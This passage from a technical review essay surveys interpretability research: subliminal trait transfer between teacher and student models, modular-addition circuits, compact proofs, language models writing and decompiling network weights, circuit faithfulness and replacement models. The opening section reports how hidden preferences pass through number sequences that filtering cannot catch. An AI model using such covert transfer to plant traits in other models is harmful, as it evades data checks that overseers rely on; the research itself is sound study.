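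*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. Cancelling the student's vector removed more than half of its new preference. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the vector has 3,584 entries, or about 7 kilobytes at 16 bits each. So someone who already has the original model needs very little extra information to describe much of the difference between it and the cat-loving teacher.

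This may explain why the effect depends so much on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect appeared with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small additions to its weight matrices, but disappeared when all the weights were trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that it is usually absent when all the weights can change freely, and that penalising the size of the change can produce it. A student that must fit the numbers with a small, simple change may do so most easily by adopting the trait that produced them. However, Tang and colleagues saw some transfer in a small model without LoRA or the optimiser that others had thought essential, so the restriction isn't strictly necessary.

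More complicated traits can also spread this way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another experiment, a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. These transfers were all partial, and the teacher and student always came from the same base model.

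Behaviour on a narrow set of inputs therefore depends on the weights but doesn't determine them. Many settings of the weights produce the same number sequences, and the one a student reaches depends on its initial weights. A person can't find any information about cats in the sequences, but training on them is enough to change the favourite animal of a student that starts with the teacher's initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made the transfer stronger, which is further evidence that the signal relies on accidental features of the weights.

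A student smaller than its teacher usually can't start from the teacher's initial weights, which weakens the effect without removing it. Tang and colleagues compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students developed a stronger preference than every control, with a median lead of 35 percentage points over their own matched controls. Between models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, 18% of the students exceeded every control, with a median lead of 1.9 points over their matched controls.

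Soft-label distillation was less selective, and passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This is partly because the teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even when the text mentions no animals. When those names were left out of the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. Filtering the text alone would not have removed this signal, because the text never contained the names.

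## Can any network's weights be translated in full into a short program or proof?

A network trained on a task with very short rules might have a short description at every level, from its answers down to its weights. Researchers have tested this for several years on small networks that do arithmetic. Since November 2026 they have also been able to study untrained networks whose weights a language model wrote directly.

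### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 gives 7 because the sum wraps around. The whole task fits on one line:

c = (a + b) mod 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with over 220,000 weights to add pairs of numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised the training pairs and only much later learned to add the others. Its final loss on the pairs it hadn't trained on was about 0.00000024, which is too low for it to have got any of them wrong.

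They then worked out how the network adds:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines the two inputs to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score Σ α_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where α_k is the strength of frequency k.
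4. The answer with the highest score wins. Each cosine is largest when its angle is zero, which happens when c is correct.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that scores high on one usually scores low on others. If all five have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

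This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores increased the loss a lot, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

The one-line rule fully describes the network's answers, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect for such a simple task. The trigonometric algorithm also describes the steps the network takes to reach them, and it is still short. Choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes 22 bits, and the five strengths take a few more.

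The weights themselves occupy over 7 million bits, and the algorithm determines almost none of them, so someone with only the algorithm could build a network that adds but couldn't reproduce this one. The algorithm doesn't specify which neurons serve which frequency, or how the circles are oriented among the 128 numbers that represent each input. Of the 512 neurons, 79 don't closely follow a formula with a single frequency. Even the number of frequencies depends on the network's design. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

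### Right scores, disputed steps

Later researchers mostly kept the formula for the scores but revised the steps. Nanda and colleagues thought the network multiplied the cosines and sines of a and b, as in the textbook identity for the cosine of a sum. This became known as the clock algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then described a "pizza" algorithm, in which the network averages the two points on the circle and doubles the angle of the midpoint. The midpoint moves towards the centre as the two points move apart, so the score becomes

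|cos(πk(a − b)/113)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

It fades to almost nothing when the points are on opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues believed that different designs led to different algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong's group. In both, the inputs to the neurons for a given frequency formed the same flat disc, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variation. The paper concludes that the clock representation is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

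The scores, however, seem to fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in a pizza network's scores, while the pizza formula explained 86%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that adding pizza terms to the clock formula barely improved the fit in networks trained with several learning rules.

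Yip and colleagues resolved most of this puzzle. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which boosts the right answer exactly where the pizza score fades. With this correction, the pizza steps produce scores that look like a clock's. A formula can therefore fit a network's outputs almost perfectly and still lead readers to infer the wrong steps, even if the network would fit in a megabyte.

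### Proofs of accuracy

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs that combine a program, called the verifier, with a mathematical argument. The verifier computes a number from the weights, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The explanation guides the design of the verifier. If the explanation describes the network badly, the guarantee still holds, but the number will be low.

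They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and 8,320 weights, calculated from its dimensions. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attends to.

The simplest verifier runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one can skip most inputs because attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on every related input with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the mixtures. Even shorter verifiers treat all sufficiently small numbers as the worst of them, or replace the full table of attention scores with the rule that larger numbers get more attention.

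| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Simplify them more cheaply | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |

The second strategy uses about four million times fewer operations and loses less than five points of accuracy. Beyond that, even a small reduction in operations lowers accuracy a lot.

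"Compact" here refers to the amount of computation a verifier does. Every verifier has to read all 8,320 weights, so none of these proofs makes the file smaller. The verifier that runs the network on every input is probably the shortest program in bits, because it is little more than a loop.

Gross and colleagues also count how many free numbers a proof leaves unexplained, a measure closer to description length. A proof that runs every input leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer to each input. The shortest proofs leave far fewer, roughly 4,000 to 8,000, but the network itself has only 8,320 weights.

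### Where the proofs got stuck

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying because they didn't understand how the network's weights pass 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. The verifier therefore had to multiply out the full matrices and check the resulting table.

The other obstacle was that small errors add up. Suppose a simplified description leaves out 100 terms, each of which pushes a score up or down by 1 at random. Together they typically shift the score by about 10, but a proof that doesn't use their signs has to allow for a shift of 100. The gap can grow when errors pass through one matrix after another. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless.

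They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, even a network with a one-line task contains information that is hard to compress. Lillicrap and Kording attribute most of a network's information to the complexity of the world, but the world's complexity can't be the source here. This information presumably comes from the random starting weights and chance events during training.

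Yip and colleagues applied the same approach to modular addition, using pizza transformers on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but they could only confirm what happens in between by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] · cos(2φ + t) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2s − t)

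The integral runs over a full circle. Here s is half the angle for a + b, and t is the angle for a candidate answer, so the right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. Each neuron has its own φ and contributes one rectangle to a numerical estimate of the area under the curve.

In the main network, the rectangles missed the true integral by 3% to 5%. The best error bound that Yip and colleagues could prove without trying every input was 48% to 70%. A bound of 100% would have proved nothing, so the explanation captures something real. But the bound is about ten to twenty times the actual error, because they again couldn't prove how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. It also covers only this step, not the accuracy of the whole network. Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched, as the explanation requires. Another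 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons.

Compact proofs may be more useful for choosing between explanations than for shortening them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups gave apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model, and it calls compact proofs a promising way to judge such cases.

### Automating the translation

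People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that learns a shared list of features for several layers of a network. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the full model.

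Automatic translation has worked better for tasks known to have short programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a method that turns small transformers trained on formal tasks into programs in a version of RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers compute. The programs were often short and readable. The successes were among networks that could handle inputs longer than any they had trained on. These were favourable cases, because handling longer inputs suggests that a network has learned a simple rule. Still, they show that training sometimes produces a network with a short program that software can recover.

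### Weights that a language model wrote

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of a small network in a single reply, without training the network or running code. They called this weight-space programming. One of the networks played a simplified Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play.

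*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. Astra's new networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original report. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, so it was not simply recalling a network it had seen.

The original Breakout network has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero. Listing the positions of those 815 takes about 4,900 bits. If 16 bits are enough for each value, the whole network can be stored without approximation in about 18,000 bits, a thirty-sixth of its size in ordinary 32-bit storage.

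Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to turn a Breakout network that Astra had written back into ordinary Python. Each worked alone and was given the weights, the architecture and the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both finished within about six minutes.

Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and over 1,000 games they had exactly the same average score. According to both programs, two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. The translation also worked on much weaker networks that other models had written, and the resulting programs reproduced those networks' mistakes.

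This is the most complete translation of any network discussed so far, because it accounts for both the answers and the steps. Nothing technically enforced the instructions, although a separate AI agent later checked and found no violations. A language model had written all the networks that Goworek and colleagues decompiled.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested the same ability on 20 unpublished games. When language models could design the architecture as well as the weights, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls such networks "programs in network form". The models usually did better when they wrote ordinary programs instead of networks.

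### Written and trained weights compared

Lehmann also compared written and trained weights in one fixed architecture with 57,289 parameters. In the written networks, 73% of the first-layer channels that read colour reuse a pattern across several colours. In the trained networks, every channel has a different pattern for each of the 16 colours. One trained network solved 90% of episodes on the levels it had practised, but only 26% after Lehmann swapped the colours. The same swap hardly changed the written networks' success. So the trained weights, which take longer to describe, also depended more on the training inputs.

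The written weights were also sensitive to noise. Random noise about a ten-millionth the size of a typical weight cut their success rate from 51% to 31%, mostly by disturbing the zeros. The weights need to be extremely precise, but they take few bits to describe because a code can describe the nonzero weights and then specify once that all the rest are zero.

Training rarely finds such solutions. Lehmann took the architectures Astra had designed and trained them from random weights. The trained networks solved 1% of episodes on new levels, compared with 89% for Astra's own weights. For many of these networks, the training algorithm had no signal about which way to change the weights.

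Written weights also do poorly when there is no obvious rule to translate. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its attempts averaged about 50% accuracy. Comparing each picture with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training the same architecture gives 97%. This fits Hinton's point that nobody found simple rules for vision. But Astra had to answer in one reply, without any pictures, so its low accuracy doesn't prove that no short program exists.

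Language models have had much less success at reading trained networks. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Opus found real patterns in the final layer. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it correctly separated the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Opus found the same two groups in their new positions, but it named every pair of categories wrongly because it assumed the standard order.

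Opus 5.5 mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.6% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. It found a feature that responds to dark green and favours one of the outputs, and it interpreted that output as "frog" when the correct label was "trees". Opus 5.5 had identified part of the calculation correctly but had no way to tell what the calculation was about. It reported that it had looked only briefly at the middle layers.

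Goworek and colleagues saw similar limits in smaller networks trained to play games. Astra usually identified where objects appear on the board, which is visible in the first layer, but it mostly missed what the actions do. In a game about whacking moles, it incorrectly inferred that the player collected them by stepping on them.

These results can't be compared fairly with the Breakout translation. Ahmed's sessions had no code to help with the arithmetic, and the networks were six times larger. Tracing 125,000 weights through every layer in a single reply may be too much for any reader. Ahmed also ran most of the tests only once. A better experiment would have a model decompile two networks of the same size that play the same game, one written and one trained, using the same tools for both.

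Existing results suggest that size isn't the main difficulty. The transformers that pick the largest of four numbers have fewer than half as many weights as the Breakout network and an even simpler task, yet people who had worked out the transformers' algorithm could not explain how they copy a number. The contrast is large even allowing for the different standards, since a proof covers every input while the Python programs only had to match in the states tested.

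For an even closer comparison, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for weights that solve modular addition in a simple architecture. Networks that learned the task in that architecture had similar periodic weights, but with a fair amount of noise. An exact description of the weights has to include that noise, even though it isn't needed to compute the answers.

Large models are even harder to translate because they have more layers over which worst-case errors accumulate, and their tasks have no known short rule to look for. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for weight-space programming, found that language models could write working controllers from scratch but lacked the precision to repair or compress large language models without seriously damaging them.

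## How much of a network does a circuit account for?

Nobody knows a short program that does everything a language model does, but many of the small jobs such a model performs have short rules. Researchers can pick one of these jobs and look for the parts of the network responsible for it. Those parts and the connections between them make up a circuit. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write many prompts that pose the same small problem, and choose a score for the model's answers.
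2. Choose a set of parts that might be responsible. One way to find candidates is to replace a single part's activations with those from a different prompt and see how much the answer changes.
3. Ablate everything outside the set, so that it no longer carries information about the particular prompt.
4. Divide the remaining score by the full model's score. The result is the circuit's faithfulness.

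This score compares only outputs, despite its name. The ablation in step 3 can set activations to zero, to their average over other prompts, or to their values on one other prompt.

### Twenty-six heads and one sentence pattern

The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" with the right name, which is the one that appears only once (here, Mary). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, does this. They used 15 templates with lists of names, places and objects, enough for about 100 million sentences. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other one. It averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

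They looked for the circuit among the attention heads, because only those move information from one word to another. They found 26 heads with seven roles:

| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each name to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that John has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing by another route, using the previous-token heads |
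| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the copying if the name movers are ablated |

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced the name signal with one for an unrelated name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they reversed the position signal instead, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name.

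"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences with three different names. The logit difference was then 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. The circuit's share of the network depends on what one counts. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and each has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights.

| What to count | Calculation | Share |
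|---|---|---|
| Heads at particular positions in a 16-token sentence | 26 / (144 × 16) | 1.1% |
| Heads | 26 / 144 | 18% |
| Weights in those heads | 26 × 4 × 768 × 64 = 5.1 million, out of 124 million | 4% |
| Weights in those heads and in everything the test never ablated | 5.1 million + 96 million, out of 124 million | 81% |

Wang and colleagues quote the 1.1%. The last figure is so much larger because they never ablated the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, or the MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons that process each token separately. Removing every MLP block after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. A careful search could probably discard much of the 96 million, since the task uses at most a few hundred of the 50,000 or so tokens in the embedding table. But the experiment doesn't show that 4% of the weights can do the task alone.

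The circuit's size in bits depends on whether its weights are counted. Picking 26 heads out of 144 takes about 95 bits, and assigning each head one of seven roles takes another 73. The weights inside those heads take 82 million bits at 16 bits per weight. The list of heads and roles is therefore a very short description for someone who already has the network, but it gives anyone else almost no information about the weights. As with modular addition, the task already had a one-line rule, and the circuit adds a readable account of the mechanism.

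### Complete or merely sufficient

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, a score of about 97%. This was better than the 26-head circuit's score, presumably because the smaller circuit leaves out heads that lower the right name's logit. A high score shows that a set of heads is enough to do the task, but not that the model uses only those heads.

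A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike. The 26-head circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one type at a time. When they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some they could not explain, which made the logit differences of the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

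Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports similar redundancy in circuits for single prompts. On average, 16 circuits of 20 neurons each reproduced the full model's probability for the next word almost exactly. For some prompts, though, the model still gave that word much of its probability after those neurons were removed.

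The circuit did help predict a mistake. Since it works by detecting a repeated name, a second mention of Mary ought to cause errors. When the sentence "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

### How the test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several other reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections at the specified word positions, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they took replacement values from single prompts instead of averages, or when they ablated heads at every word position. The circuit also scored higher on sentences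 that mention the repeated name first.

A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher figures by dividing first. Scores on single prompts varied widely, so the 87% describes the circuit's average behaviour better than its behaviour on any single prompt.

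Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting activations to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must also include the parts that supply it. The choice of score can also narrow the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on such sentences as 79.7%, far below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, probably because its scoring requires the right name to beat every other token, while Wang and colleagues compared only the two names.

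The circuit carries over to some other prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites work by Nainani and colleagues, who found that the model uses the same circuit on altered prompts, with extra connections from the input.

A circuit's size also depends on the score one demands. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports how many connections a circuit for this task needed in one model:

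| Required faithfulness | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the ordinary model, going from 85% to 95% made the circuit 16 times as large. This resembles the heavy tail that Lillicrap and Kording describe, but it occurs within a single task that has a one-line rule. The adversarially trained model, which was trained on inputs designed to cause errors, needed far fewer connections to reach the highest percentages, so the heavy tail isn't a property of the task.

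### Circuits made of features

A single attention head may do several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to use in an explanation. Samuel Marks and colleagues instead built circuits from features, which they found with sparse autoencoders. These are small extra networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and many respond to a recognisable kind of input, so a circuit made of them should be easier to understand.

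However, an autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, so sparse feature circuits include error nodes, which hold whatever the features miss. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that removing the error nodes from the main channel between layers severely disrupted the model and limited its performance. Part of such a circuit's score therefore comes from numbers that nobody has interpreted. The same problem affects attribution graphs, which trace one prompt at a time through a substitute network.

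The other difficulty is the size of the circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, say that sparse feature circuits need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. A circuit that large is impossible to follow, so people interpret a much smaller selection of its nodes and connections. The full circuit's score doesn't apply to that selection, which must be tested separately.

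Autoencoder features may not give smaller circuits than the neurons a model already has. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons work as well as these features for building small circuits.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the units used to explain it. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the spread of one concept over many neurons.

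The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 or less. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right choice. Everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at the same task loss.

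One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections in total, so a full account of them would have to explain 32 more.

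Other circuits are harder to separate from the rest of the model. The circuit that determines how many brackets should close a list needs only a few connections, but its main components have 283 connections. It measures nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

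Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. With the number of weights fixed, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations, but the results are preliminary.

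Sparse weights can also take little space to store. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording its position takes about 11.4 bits and its value takes 16. Ten million nonzero weights would then take as much space as a dense model with 17 million weights. However, Gao and colleagues compared circuit sizes rather than file sizes.

The essay *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication with three language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created the behaviour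 by removing particular nodes.

Some nodes also changed their meaning after the rest of the network was removed. In another task, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the pruned circuits seem to have done this, since they failed when both names had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of those prompts.

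These experiments mostly set ablated nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The fault also lies in the pruning rather than in sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

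### Adding up thousands of circuits

We can infer little from a short circuit for one task about how long a description of the whole network would be. A lookup table with a million unrelated entries has a short circuit for every entry but no short description overall. Researchers also tend to choose tasks with short rules. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it has an interpretable algorithm, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits seemed simple.

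Suppose somebody collected circuits for thousands of tasks. If each entry listed its circuit's 5.1 million weights separately, 25 entries would take more space than all of GPT-2 small. Listing each head once, with an index of the tasks that use it, would avoid this repetition. But if each task used 26 heads at random, 20 tasks would involve 98% of the heads. After that, the collection would contain nearly all the attention weights plus an index, so it would be more informative than the weight file but no shorter.

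Real circuits overlap more than random ones, at least when their parts are large. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, cite a finding by Jack Merullo and colleagues that the circuit for completing names in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with one for naming the colours of objects. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared circuits for 200 individual facts in GPT-2 Large and found that they shared far more parts than random sets of parts of the same size.

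Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models. The circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. On average, two tasks' circuits shared 56% of the parts that appeared in either one. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, including 14 MLP blocks, which are half of the model's MLP blocks and contain about a billion weights. A collection of such circuits would therefore grow slowly as tasks were added, but mostly because every circuit contains the same huge components, which reveal little about any one task.

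These figures come from one method of finding circuits. A second method gave less overlap between tasks, and the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts. The contents of the collection would therefore depend heavily on the method used to find the circuits.

The results were almost the reverse when the parts were single neurons. Circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for two sets of science questions from the same source, and ablating a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons varied between examples of the same task. Llama-3.2-3B has 229,376 MLP neurons, and Li and Subramani counted the top 10% for each example, or about 22,900. At the median rate they found, only about 900 of those belonged to the task's shared circuit. Many of the others may hardly matter, since the 10% was a fixed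 cutoff. Circuits made of autoencoder features did little better in the one model they tried.

At 900 neurons each, about 250 non-overlapping circuits would use every MLP neuron in the model, so circuits for thousands of tasks must share neurons. No published study seems to have measured how much circuits overlap at that scale, and six tasks are too few to extrapolate from.

Reusing a part of a network shortens the list of weights, but it may not shorten an explanation. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that an attention head used in several tasks often produces a different output in each, so an explanation would have to cover what it does in every one. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. At that pace, one researcher would need about 40 years to interpret circuits for 10,000 tasks. If each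 explanation filled a page, the 10,000 pages would still be far shorter than a large model's list of weights, but nobody knows what fraction of the model's behaviour those tasks would cover.

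## Are replacement models shorter than the models they replace?

A replacement model is a whole network rebuilt from parts that are easier to read, an alternative to collecting circuits one task at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both replace the MLP blocks and keep the original attention heads and embeddings.

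### Features that write to many layers

The replacement model uses a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. An ordinary transcoder receives the same input as one MLP block and learns to produce the same output, using many features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder can't replace a block because it only reproduces the activations it receives. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Neighbouring layers often repeat a feature, and one cross-layer feature can replace all the copies.

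Let x_ℓ be the activations that reach layer ℓ for one token, and let y_ℓ be the output of its MLP block. An encoder E_ℓ computes the features:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

JumpReLU keeps each number that exceeds a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Decoders then estimate the block's output from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_(k→ℓ) · a_k, for k = 1 to ℓ

In a three-layer network, a feature in layer 1 therefore has three decoder vectors, while a feature in layer 3 has one. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. So a transcoder learns from the output of every block, whereas a distilled student usually learns only from the network's final output.

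The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and the largest for Haiku has 30 million. Only about a hundred are active on any one token.

When the largest transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLP blocks, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by choosing only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The replacement is still a poor copy, since it differs on half of these harder tokens. One reason is that the transcoder was trained on the original's activations, but each layer of the replacement model receives activations already altered by earlier errors, so errors compound.

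Errors can also do more damage than they appear to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one sparse autoencoder at one layer made a language model predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Published scores understated this damage because they counted equal rises in loss as equally bad, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. The estimate is rough because the conversion to computation relies on extrapolated trends, and it concerns older autoencoders.

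### Counting the parameters

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, give a formula for their size:

N = (L(L − 1)/2 + L) · e · d²

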